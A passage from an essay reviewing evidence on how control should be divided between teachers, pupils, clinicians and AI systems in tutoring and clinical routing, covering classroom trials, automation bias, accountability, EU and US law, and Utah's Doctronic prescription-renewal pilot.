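A version of the experiment more relevant to medicine removed the lock-in, so participants could overrule the helper's answer after seeing it. Forced handover was the most accurate arrangement in this version. The software decided when a person needed a second answer, and the person decided what to do with it. A clinic could divide the work the same way, but it could not use the same trigger for the handover, because a mathematics quiz can tell people at once that they were wrong, whereas a doctor who misjudges a patient may not find out for weeks.

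## Who should decide when a pupil moves on?

Classroom orchestration means planning, monitoring and coordinating a whole class's activities in real time. It includes deciding when each pupil moves between explanation, practice, group work and a test. Teachers have often moved everyone at once. AI tutors let each pupil move at her own pace, which creates far more routing decisions than one teacher can make.

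Suppose 30 pupils each reach a transition every ten minutes. In a 50-minute lesson, that makes

30 × 5 = 150 transitions

or one every 20 seconds. A teacher who approved each one would have no time left to teach, and pupils would sit idle while they waited for her.

Mistakes are usually easier to undo in a classroom than in a clinic. If an AI tutor sends a twelve-year-old to a fractions test too early, she gets a low score and goes back to practice. But small mistakes add up if the tutor keeps her on easy problems for a whole term, and a low score is harder to undo if the test affects her grade.

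Schools also have a different aim from clinics. A clinic wants the quickest safe route to the right treatment, but in a school much of the learning comes from the work along the way, so a quicker route can teach less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Unrestricted access raised scores during practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version with safeguards, including teacher-designed hints, largely avoided this drop. A newer model than GPT-4 wouldn't necessarily be safer, because the better a tool is at solving the problem, the less the pupil has to do herself.

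### Sharing one transition between teacher, pupil and software

The most direct research on who should control classroom transitions concerns the move from working alone to working with a partner. In *Exploring Human–AI Control Over Dynamic Transitions Between Individual and Collaborative Learning*, Echeverria, Holstein and colleagues (2020) tried out several ways of dividing this decision. They simulated shared control in a classroom pilot, then held workshops and interviews with pupils and teachers. They concluded that teachers, pupils and software should share control, and that the right division depends on the classroom, the teacher and what the pupils already know.

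Teachers seem to want the software's advice but prefer to make the decision themselves. Yang, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) surveyed 54 mathematics teachers, who wanted the AI to propose pairs of pupils, explain its reasons and point out risky pairings. They were hesitant to let it pair pupils automatically, even when they were busy.

The Pair-Up studies then tested a working system with 5 teachers and 199 pupils over 22 lessons. Pupils solved problems alone with one AI tutor and in pairs with another. The teacher's screen showed each pupil's progress and suggested pairs, and the teacher decided who worked together and when. The teachers managed these transitions and valued them. But Yang, Echeverria and colleagues (2023) found that pupils wanted more control than teachers were willing to give. The studies tested whether the arrangement was workable, so they don't show whether pupils learned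 more from it.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency*, looked for a compromise. Seventeen teachers and 13 pupils took part. Some helped invent designs, and then 15 teachers and 10 pupils ranked 34 of them, shown as storyboards. The table gives the average rank, from 1 (favourite) to 5 (least liked), for five ways of deciding when partner work starts.

| Who decides when partner work starts | Pupils | Teachers |
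|---|---|---|
| Pupil presses a "ready" button, teacher starts it | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Pupil can ask to keep working alone, teacher decides | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Whole class starts together | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Teacher decides | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Pupil decides | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Pupils liked deciding alone least. Some worried that classmates would pick their friends and never do the work. Pupils even preferred to let the teacher choose partners.

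The "ready" button is a good design because the pupil supplies information that the teacher lacks, and the teacher can still say no. The design depends on pupils knowing when they are ready, which one teacher doubted, especially for pupils who need extra support. The study was also small, and people may want something different in a real lesson than they chose on a storyboard. None of the five options let the software start the partner work, so the ranking provides little evidence about full autonomy.

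How a transition happens also matters. Both groups ranked saving unfinished work for later as the best option and stopping partner work as soon as the teacher ends it as the worst. Software that moves pupils on without warning would probably annoy them even if its timing were right.

### When a tutor approves every message

The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi tested much stricter supervision in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). In the trial, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools used Eedi's mathematics platform. When pupils got the first question in a unit wrong, they received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor, depending on their group. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, an AI model trained for teaching. A human tutor had to approve, edit or replace every LearnLM message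 before the pupil saw it.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised AI did about as well as human tutors and clearly better than hints. The last row is the best measure of learning because it covers a new topic. LearnLM beat human tutors by 5.5 points there, which is promising, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

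Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited the other 926. The most common reason for editing was pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of edits, or about 11% of all drafts. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer. One tutor described pupils responding with "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

Tutors used their control mainly to change when the conversation moved on. We don't know whether this improved learning, because no pupils used LearnLM without supervision. The tutors may have kept frustrated pupils from giving up, or they may have cut short some useful struggle.

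The tutors also did not control when a pupil moved on to the next unit. The platform followed a fixed rule, moving a pupil on as soon as she answered one question correctly or after she got four wrong. Some pupils therefore moved on without having shown any sign of understanding.

Although tutors approved every message, each could supervise several chats at once. Fourteen of the 17 tutors chose this as LearnLM's most useful feature. The trial couldn't measure how much time it saved, because tutors switched between supervising and teaching during the same lessons.

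*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial that left tutors in charge of the conversation. In the trial, 783 tutors taught 1,013 American pupils by chat, and about half of the tutors could press a button for suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Pupils whose tutors had the button were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of the lesson. The gain was as high as 9 points for pupils with lower-rated tutors.

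Here too, a fixed rule required a pupil to pass the test before moving to the next lesson. The AI improved her chances of passing but did not decide whether she had passed. Tutors clicked on the tool a little over 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions, or about once per session, so even light use may help a weaker tutor. The trial wasn't set up to show whether the gains lasted until the end of the year.

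### Do teachers notice the software's mistakes?

There is much less evidence on automation bias among teachers than among clinicians. Medical researchers have planted errors in AI advice and counted how often clinicians followed the incorrect advice. In education, much of the discussion is warnings and observations. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) warns against blindly accepting AI scores, but relies largely on research from other fields. It suggests hiding the AI's decision until the end, so that it doesn't influence the marker from the start.

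In one pilot of AI grading, teachers valued the AI's written comments more than its scores, and they stepped in when a comment didn't match the grade (*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, 2025). It is mildly reassuring that they did not treat the AI's output as final, but such mismatches are easy to see. The pilot did not test how often teachers would accept a plausible but wrong grade.

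The LearnLM trial has a similar gap. The LearnLM Team reports only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, but its description of the check suggests that reviewers looked for errors only among the messages tutors had edited. If a tutor had approved a wrong explanation without changing it, the check would have missed it. LearnLM was probably accurate, since it received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. But the error count doesn't measure how well tutors catch errors.

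A better test would give teachers a dashboard that wrongly marks some pupils as ready and fails to flag some who are stuck. The dashboard should also include plenty of correct flags, to show whether teachers overrule those. I expect the stuck pupils it misses to be the bigger problem, because a teacher with 30 pupils may use the flags to decide whom to visit.

### AI tutors without a teacher

AI tutors have also done well without supervision, at least in short sessions with motivated adults. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, practising for the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school. Each took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. The AI tutors chose what to teach, planned the lesson and wrote the practice problems themselves.

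On average, the AI tutors raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did. Their gains were 0.6 points below those of human tutors, with a plausible range from 2.2 points below to 1.0 above. The researchers counted the two as equivalent if the whole range lay within about 4 points of no difference. The results met that standard for the whole exam and for mathematics, but not for the verbal section. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents per session in computing, compared with an assumed $75 for a human, and a school would lose much of that saving if a person had to approve each step.

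This is strong evidence that software can run a single lesson, but weaker evidence about how it would work in a school. The researchers excluded sessions in which people made little effort or often switched to other browser tabs, and pupils who do these things may need a teacher. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. Handshake AI, the company behind the study, also seems to have used few human tutors, judging by the very low degrees of freedom (1.59) in its test of equivalence.

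A British trial compared the AI tutor Medly with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports average scores of 13.95 marks with Medly and 11.39 without it. But 285 of the 929 pupils never took the final test, including 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the Medly group. The trial understates Medly's benefit if the control group lost mainly weaker pupils, and overstates it if the group lost mainly stronger ones.

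*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) isolated the effect of routing, which neither trial did. The researchers ran a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools and analysed the results of 770 students. Everyone had the same lessons and chatbot. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while software chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

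The software estimates how well a student performs at the start, how good she could become with practice, and how fast she learns. It updates these estimates using the number of serious attempts she makes at each problem and the quality of her questions to the chatbot. It then simulates many sequences of problems, picks the one that should help her most, and gives her only the first problem in it. After she solves that problem, it repeats the process.

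Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some programming gained almost nothing. The adaptive and comparison groups solved about the same number of problems, and the benefit seems to have come from spending more time and making more attempts.

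This trial is the best evidence here for letting software make a routing decision in teaching. But the decision was narrow, because people had already fixed the order of the modules and the minimum number of harder problems, and students had to solve each problem before continuing. The trial compared the software with a fixed sequence, so it doesn't show that software chooses better than a teacher would. The Hechinger Report also points out that the students were volunteers.

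### What happens when pupils control the help

The pupil can also decide for herself when to move on. This takes none of the teacher's time, and she may know better than anyone whether an explanation made sense. But she might choose the easy option.

Letting students decide when to get help can greatly affect how much they learn. In a chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues, more than 200 students trained for 12 weeks with an AI that gave tips at key moments. The two groups differed only in that one also had a button for requesting help at any time. Students with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without it, as one of the researchers explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*.

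The students with the button knew they were relying on it too much, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. They also played 24% fewer training games, which may explain part of the difference. Strong players resisted the button no better than beginners, although highly motivated students lost less.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which AI help improved people's work in mathematics and reading but left them less persistent and less accurate once it was removed. The paper's own data, from millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, suggest that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. These data are observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

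However, unrestricted access to AI doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who couldn't on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

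The difference probably comes from what the help replaced. Most of these undergraduates asked the AI to explain ideas, which left them more time for reading, whereas the chess students used it to avoid the decisions they were supposed to be practising. The gains faded for undergraduates who had the AI write for them, but this comparison is weak because they chose to work that way and made up only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

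Pupils can also share control with the software. Yang and colleagues cite research by Corbalan and colleagues in which learners put in more effort and learned more when they and the system chose tasks together. A tutor could offer the twelve-year-old three fractions problems of suitable difficulty and let her pick one, but show her a solution only after she has tried it.

### Building the decision into the tool

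Teachers can make some routing decisions before the lesson starts. *Policy-Governed LLM Routing with Intent Matching for Instrument Laboratories* (Olowe and Chitnis, 2026) describes a router built for university electronics labs, where the instructor sets how much help students can get.

| Hint level | What the student gets | Control |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A quick check or minimal prompt | No approval |
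| L1 | A guided hint for finding the fault | The tool also asks for the student's reasoning |
| L2 | Part of a worked example | Uses up some of a budget, with limits on repeated requests |
| L3 | A complete solution | A teaching assistant must approve it |

The router compares each question with a library of 89 common ones. If it finds a close enough match, it follows the instructor's settings for that question, including which model answers and how much help it may give. Otherwise it uses a rough rule based on the question's length and complexity. Building a library takes an instructor two to three hours per lab.

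In simulations, the rules increased from 1.4 turns to 3.6 a measure of how long students worked before they got a detailed hint. This shows that the router follows instructions, but Olowe and Chitnis did not test whether students learn more. They also ran 100 questions through real models, but they selected the questions themselves, so we don't know how the router would handle unexpected ones. L3 works like a clinical approval gate, except that here a delay may help by giving the student time to keep trying.

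Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026) describe ITAS, a tutoring system for a graduate course in quantum computing. In an early prototype, one language model planned, taught and set the pace, and it skipped steps in the lesson. The researchers split the work between two agents, but the teaching agent still sometimes moved on too early or missed a student's explicit statement that she was ready. They then added buttons that let students say they were ready, confused or in need of a hint.

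In the current version, a student moves on by submitting her work at a checkpoint, where an AI grader decides whether it passes. The grader checks both the result and the method, because a student can get the right output without understanding the idea. No component predicts when a student is ready. Three other agents answer questions about the videos, the code and the concepts, and a fourth combines their answers.

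This design removes a difficult inference by letting the student decide when to try, but an AI grader still makes the important routing decision of whether she moves on. If it wrongly fails her, she is stuck, and if it wrongly passes her, she goes on without the understanding she needs. The grader's error rate is therefore important, but the ITAS pilot can't show how much it matters, because only five students used the system and the pilot did not measure learning. Someone also needs to notice when a student never submits anything. The instructor can ask another agent about patterns in the class's activity, and twice acted on what it showed.

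Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2025), in *A Design Science Blueprint for an Orchestrated AI Assistant in Doctoral Supervision*, propose that students themselves send the AI's output to a supervisor for review. This untested design would save supervisors time, but it would miss any mistake the student didn't suspect. A doctoral student may often know when to ask for a review, but a twelve-year-old who has misunderstood fractions may feel quite confident.

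### Dividing the decisions in a lesson

The evidence supports different controls for different transitions when a school uses an AI tutor. The table is a reasonable starting point, though nobody has tested all these controls together.

| Transition | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Explanation → practice | The pupil, who can go back at any time |
| One practice problem → the next | Software, within limits that the teacher sets |
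| Attempt → hint or solution | Software, following the teacher's rules and requiring a real attempt first |
| Working alone → working with a partner | The pupil signals that she is ready, and the teacher starts it |
| Practice → test that doesn't count | The pupil or the software, and the teacher can stop it |
| Practice → test that affects a grade | The teacher |
| Any phase → teacher | The pupil or the software, without needing approval |

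If 15 of the lesson's 150 transitions need the teacher, she handles one about every three minutes instead of every 20 seconds. She can spend the time between them with pupils, including some the software hasn't flagged.

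## Who answers for the decision, and what does the law allow?

A clinic could have good reasons to keep a doctor in control of some transitions even if the consultation assistant made better decisions than she did. When a decision turns out badly, the patient may want a person to answer for it. The right choice may also depend on which risks he is willing to take. And a fault in one widely used router could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

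### Owning the risk

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argued for clinicians' accountability in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases. But deciding what to do about a diagnosis means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and they argue that no "correct" answer can settle that choice. They see the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision.

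Suppose guidelines favour a higher dose of blood-pressure tablets for the 58-year-old, but he drives a van for a living and already gets dizzy on the current dose. A doctor might reasonably leave the dose alone. If he then has a stroke, she has to explain why she departed from the guideline.

Parsons and Rodman also argue that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. This is partly a claim about the quality of decisions, so researchers could test it, and it might be wrong. Fear of blame can make doctors more careful, but it can also make them order unnecessary tests.

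The claim that someone must answer for the decision doesn't depend on accuracy. Answering for a decision involves several duties, and a company could perform some of them. It can pay compensation and, if the software keeps good records, explain the decision. It can't easily replace the doctor who agreed on the risk with the patient and will see him again next month. It is unclear how much accuracy patients would give up for that relationship, and they probably differ.

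Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician really owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves a plan without reading it meets neither condition, so their argument supports using a few gates, each with time to think, rather than many quick approvals.

The American Medical Association (AMA) took a similar position in August 2026, in a framework released with the Digital Medicine Society. Axios reports that the AMA expects technology to change doctors' individual tasks but not their main responsibilities, which include human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of the technology. For routing, it is difficult to decide which transitions count as judgment. Ending the history-taking could be routine for one patient and a difficult judgment for another. The AMA also represents people whose work AI might replace, so its arguments,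 like those of AI investors, should be examined carefully.

### Whose values?

The van driver has to weigh dizziness now against a possible stroke later. A doctor can ask him which matters more, but he can also answer that question in software. The argument from values therefore supports giving the patient a say more clearly than giving the doctor one.

Patients cannot see some of the value judgments in these tools. The threshold for escalation, for example, reflects a view about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one heart attack. A doctor who approves the final plan has no influence over a threshold that an engineer set months earlier, so she or her colleagues would need a say in setting it.

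In schools, too, a teacher may put a shy pupil with a partner to build her confidence, even if the software predicts that she would learn more about fractions by working alone. The software can weigh her confidence against her progress in fractions only if someone has decided how much each one matters.

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the law professor Hank Greely distinguishes control over individual cases from control over the system. He would not require a human in the direct use of AI if developers can prove that it works at least as well without one. He would still want humans to decide whether and how to use AI.

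### One fault, many patients

A faulty router can make the same mistake with every patient it serves, whereas doctors make different mistakes at different times. Suppose 10,000 patients a month describe a tight chest in everyday words. If doctors independently miss 2% of them, they miss about 200 a month, spread across many clinics.

Now suppose one router serves all these patients and its developer updates it monthly. It normally misses nobody, but one update in 200 makes it miss everyone for a month. The average is

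10,000 ÷ 200 = 50 missed patients a month

or a quarter of the doctors' total. On this measure the router is much better, but in its one bad month it misses 10,000 people. They can't get a useful second opinion from another clinic if that clinic uses the same router.

Humans can limit the damage from a fault without approving every case. Suppose clinicians promptly read a random 5% of conversations and recognise the fault in half of the affected ones they read. They have about a 95% chance of finding it before it reaches more than 120 patients. If they read the sample only at the end of the month, the fault could reach all 10,000 patients before anyone notices.

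Doctors share errors too, for example when they follow the same mistaken guideline. A developer can also correct software for everyone within hours, while changing doctors' habits may take years. The risk of a shared fault is therefore a strong argument for prompt sampling, gradual updates and a way to switch the router off, but a weaker one for putting a gate on every case.

### Blame without control

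A human supervisor can make a system look accountable without making it safer. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this role a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the cases Elish studied, a human operator with limited control absorbed the blame for a failure, which protected the technology and the organisation behind it.

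A doctor might have one minute for a review that needs six. Her name is on the approval, but the orchestrator chose the questions, and the clinic's managers decided how many cases she had to clear. If she misses something, the managers can blame her without changing the questions or her caseload.

This is a good objection to control in name only. The doctor can fairly be held responsible only if the clinic gives her enough time, the full transcript and the power to stop the case. The clinic should also record how long she had and what the screen showed her, so that investigators can examine more than her final click.

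Requiring a review can also keep people from getting care at all. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 US deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The rule that looks safest may hurt a patient whose tablets run out while he waits for an appointment.

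But we can't infer from the 125,000 deaths how many lives automated renewals would save. People also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals would not solve most of those problems. A fair comparison would weigh the benefit to patients who would otherwise go without the drug against the harm from bad renewals.

### Licensing the software

If no clinician approves the individual case, the developer or the system itself could carry more of the responsibility. In May 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* that regulators license autonomous clinical AI. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) reproduces their definition of such AI as agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Wachter and Emanuel agree on licensing even though they disagree about how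 much a doctor adds to a good AI.

Penn LDI, a health policy institute, summarises the idea as treating the AI like a human clinician, who needs a licence and supervision. Bergman and his co-authors consider this especially important for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out unsupervised. An orchestrator with full autonomy would fit that description.

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* whether it was time to license AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. Device clearance works for software that checks a scan for one disease, but a language model can attempt almost any clinical task.

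If licensing followed the human model closely, the consultation assistant would first pass tests and then work under supervision. After that, it could act alone within a fixed scope, such as renewing blood-pressure tablets for stable adults. The regulator would check its results, investigate complaints and suspend the licence if necessary. To cover routing, the licence would also need to specify when the assistant may stop asking questions and when it must call a doctor.

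Some groups have already drafted laws for clinical AI. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) separates informational systems from autonomous ones and sorts conditions into risk tiers, from preventive to critical. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider, with an advisory board and state-funded payment. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have advanced licensing bills that require audits.

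Licensing software raises two problems that licensing doctors doesn't. First, a developer can replace the model behind a licensed product overnight, so the licence would have to cover a particular version or require new tests after major changes. Second, a medical board can suspend one doctor without closing a region's clinics, but suspending a system that serves 100,000 patients would cut off all of them at once. Regulators might hesitate to suspend it, so they should require a backup plan before granting the licence.

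### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

The Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness may not be enough. Article 26 is more practical because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave its reviewers no time or authority would find it hard to argue that it had met this standard.

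Neither article requires a human to approve every decision. Article 14 ties the level of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a system that acts without prior approval but that a clinician can stop might comply.

Under the EU AI Act, medical software is generally high-risk if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside body to assess it. The Act also lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk, along with systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer the pupil's learning. An AI tutor that uses a fractions test to choose the next topic fits that last description. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A tutor that builds a record of each pupil's abilities may well do that.

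EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these rules, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Education and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, schools and hospitals in the EU therefore don't yet have to meet Article 14, but data protection and medical device law already apply.

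### What American law allows

United States law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must advise a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendation independently and not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly does not qualify. Under guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

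The consultation assistant might therefore be exempt when it drafts a plan for a doctor, but not when it sends the plan straight to the patient. The exemption resembles a gate, except that it depends on whether the doctor *can* review the reasoning, not on whether she does. It also fits routing poorly, because the doctor can't tell from the reasons for a recommendation which questions the assistant never asked.

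Axios reports that in August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on assessing medical devices that use generative AI much as physicians are evaluated. This approach would bring device regulation closer to licensing, but the paper has no legal force.

Some states have set stricter limits on AI therapy. Illinois's HB 1806, passed in 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and other support. It bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic communication with clients, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. A 2025 Nevada law bars companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care.

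Experts disagree about whether such limits should be permanent. In *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman argues that a human must always be involved. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team tested the therapy chatbot Therabot under human monitoring, thinks no generative AI is ready to treat patients alone yet, but that evidence could change this. The psychologist Robert Levenson warns against judging AI by a few horrifying cases without comparing its failure rate with that of human therapists. Alison Darcy lists the World Health Organization, the AMA and the American Psychological and Psychiatric Associations among the bodies that want more clinical oversight of chatbots.

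Jacobson's position seems the most reasonable of these. A permanent ban would be hard to defend if good trials showed that unsupervised AI helped people who had no therapist, but his own trial can't show this because people monitored the chatbot.

### What schools are told

Official guidance for schools puts educators in charge but rarely mentions individual transitions. In July 2025, the US Department of Education told schools they could spend federal money on AI, including AI tutoring, if they followed existing rules. It asked for "educator-led" use, in which AI supports teachers and does not replace them. A school could follow this advice by having a teacher approve every test or only set the tutor's limits.

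In England, the Department for Education's policy on generative AI leaves professional responsibility for a document with the person and organisation that produced it, whichever tool they used. The rules for formal qualifications are stricter. Ofqual, the exams regulator, said in 2024 that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. These rules cover grading but leave most of an AI tutor's smaller decisions to the school and the developer.

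### Utah's prescribing pilots

The best-known attempt to let AI act without case-by-case approval is in Utah, where the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The pilot began with physicians reviewing renewals before they reached a pharmacy, and they have probably reviewed most of the renewals so far, although Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that no doctor was required.

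Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with other regulators to suspend particular rules for a company during a trial. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets a 12-month term with one possible extension. Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The agreement covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

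The patient first proves his identity and photographs his prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks this against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks why he takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in his health. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves the renewal.

The agreement requires escalation to a physician if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is complex or raises safety concerns. Patients can ask for a human review at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a physician. But if the software can't read the label or match the patient's name to it, the agreement directs the patient to a technical support address, which could leave someone who has run out of tablets unable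 to get more.

Human review decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Renewals covered | When a physician reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | After it has gone |
| 3 | All later patients | Monthly check of 5% to 10% |

Only phase 1 has a gate, so from phase 2 onwards the patient may have taken the drug before anyone checks the decision. This puts the tool at A3 on Liu and Liu's gradient. The monthly checks in phase 3 could find a shared fault, but perhaps only after it had persisted for several weeks.

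The state seems to have tightened the first phase. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that Doctronic had to complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before moving on. Testing each class separately is sensible because success with allergy tablets is weak evidence of safety with blood thinners. Still, 250 renewals without an error would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, 12 in every 1,000 phase 2 renewals would be wrong and go through before a physician saw them.

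### What the pilot has found

Few results have been published. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data on 2,317 requests from January to September, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the broadcaster KUER published. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the requests, or about a quarter at most. Phase 1 requires 250 completed renewals per class, so at most two of the nine classes could have finished it.

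Doctronic has reported 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Agreement is a weak test if the reviewing doctors have already seen the AI's decision, because automation bias could make them more likely to agree. Zero adverse events in fewer than 600 renewals would also be consistent with a true rate of about one in 200, and patients who were harmed might not have told the company.

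In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI about a safety concern. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals, so if those were the ones reviewed, the rate is more than 2%. That is too high to remove physician review for a drug that could do serious harm, though it might be acceptable for a vitamin supplement. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

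After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefits were due in later phases.

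More basically, the escalation rules may lack the data they need. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, noted that public documents don't show that the AI can see a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. If the 58-year-old's kidneys have begun to fail and he doesn't know it, he could answer every question honestly and still get the wrong renewal.

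The policy office agreed in its May memorandum that such records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it recommended only encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, without requiring either. It pointed out that pharmacists in Utah can already give emergency refills based on dispensing records alone, and argued that the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the list includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine, which patients need blood tests to use safely.

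The memorandum proposed stronger controls for some riskier drugs. It would remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would need to see a physician at around 90 days and whenever they had any warning sign of bleeding. These requirements are well chosen, because wrongly renewing such a drug can cause a fatal bleed.

### Who is responsible in Utah?

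The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies against Doctronic, but it reduces the professional accountability that Parsons and Rodman want. Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce certain conduct rules against a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and relies on the AI without dealing with the patient. This avoids making that clinician a moral crumple zone, but it also means the prescription may carry the name of someone who never considered the case and won't face discipline over it.

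Doctronic also tried to limit its responsibility through its terms of service. In May, the policy office objected to a clause that said the company could not be liable for malpractice, and to a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, published at the end of August, still described terms that capped damages and required patients to use individual arbitration. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but the health law scholar Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out who is liable.

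Doctors on the state's licensing board have opposed the pilot. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for phase 1, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens once physicians no longer review every renewal.

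State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

By October, Utah had four pilots, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported.

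| Company | What the AI does | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 common medicines | Review before sending, then after, then by sample |
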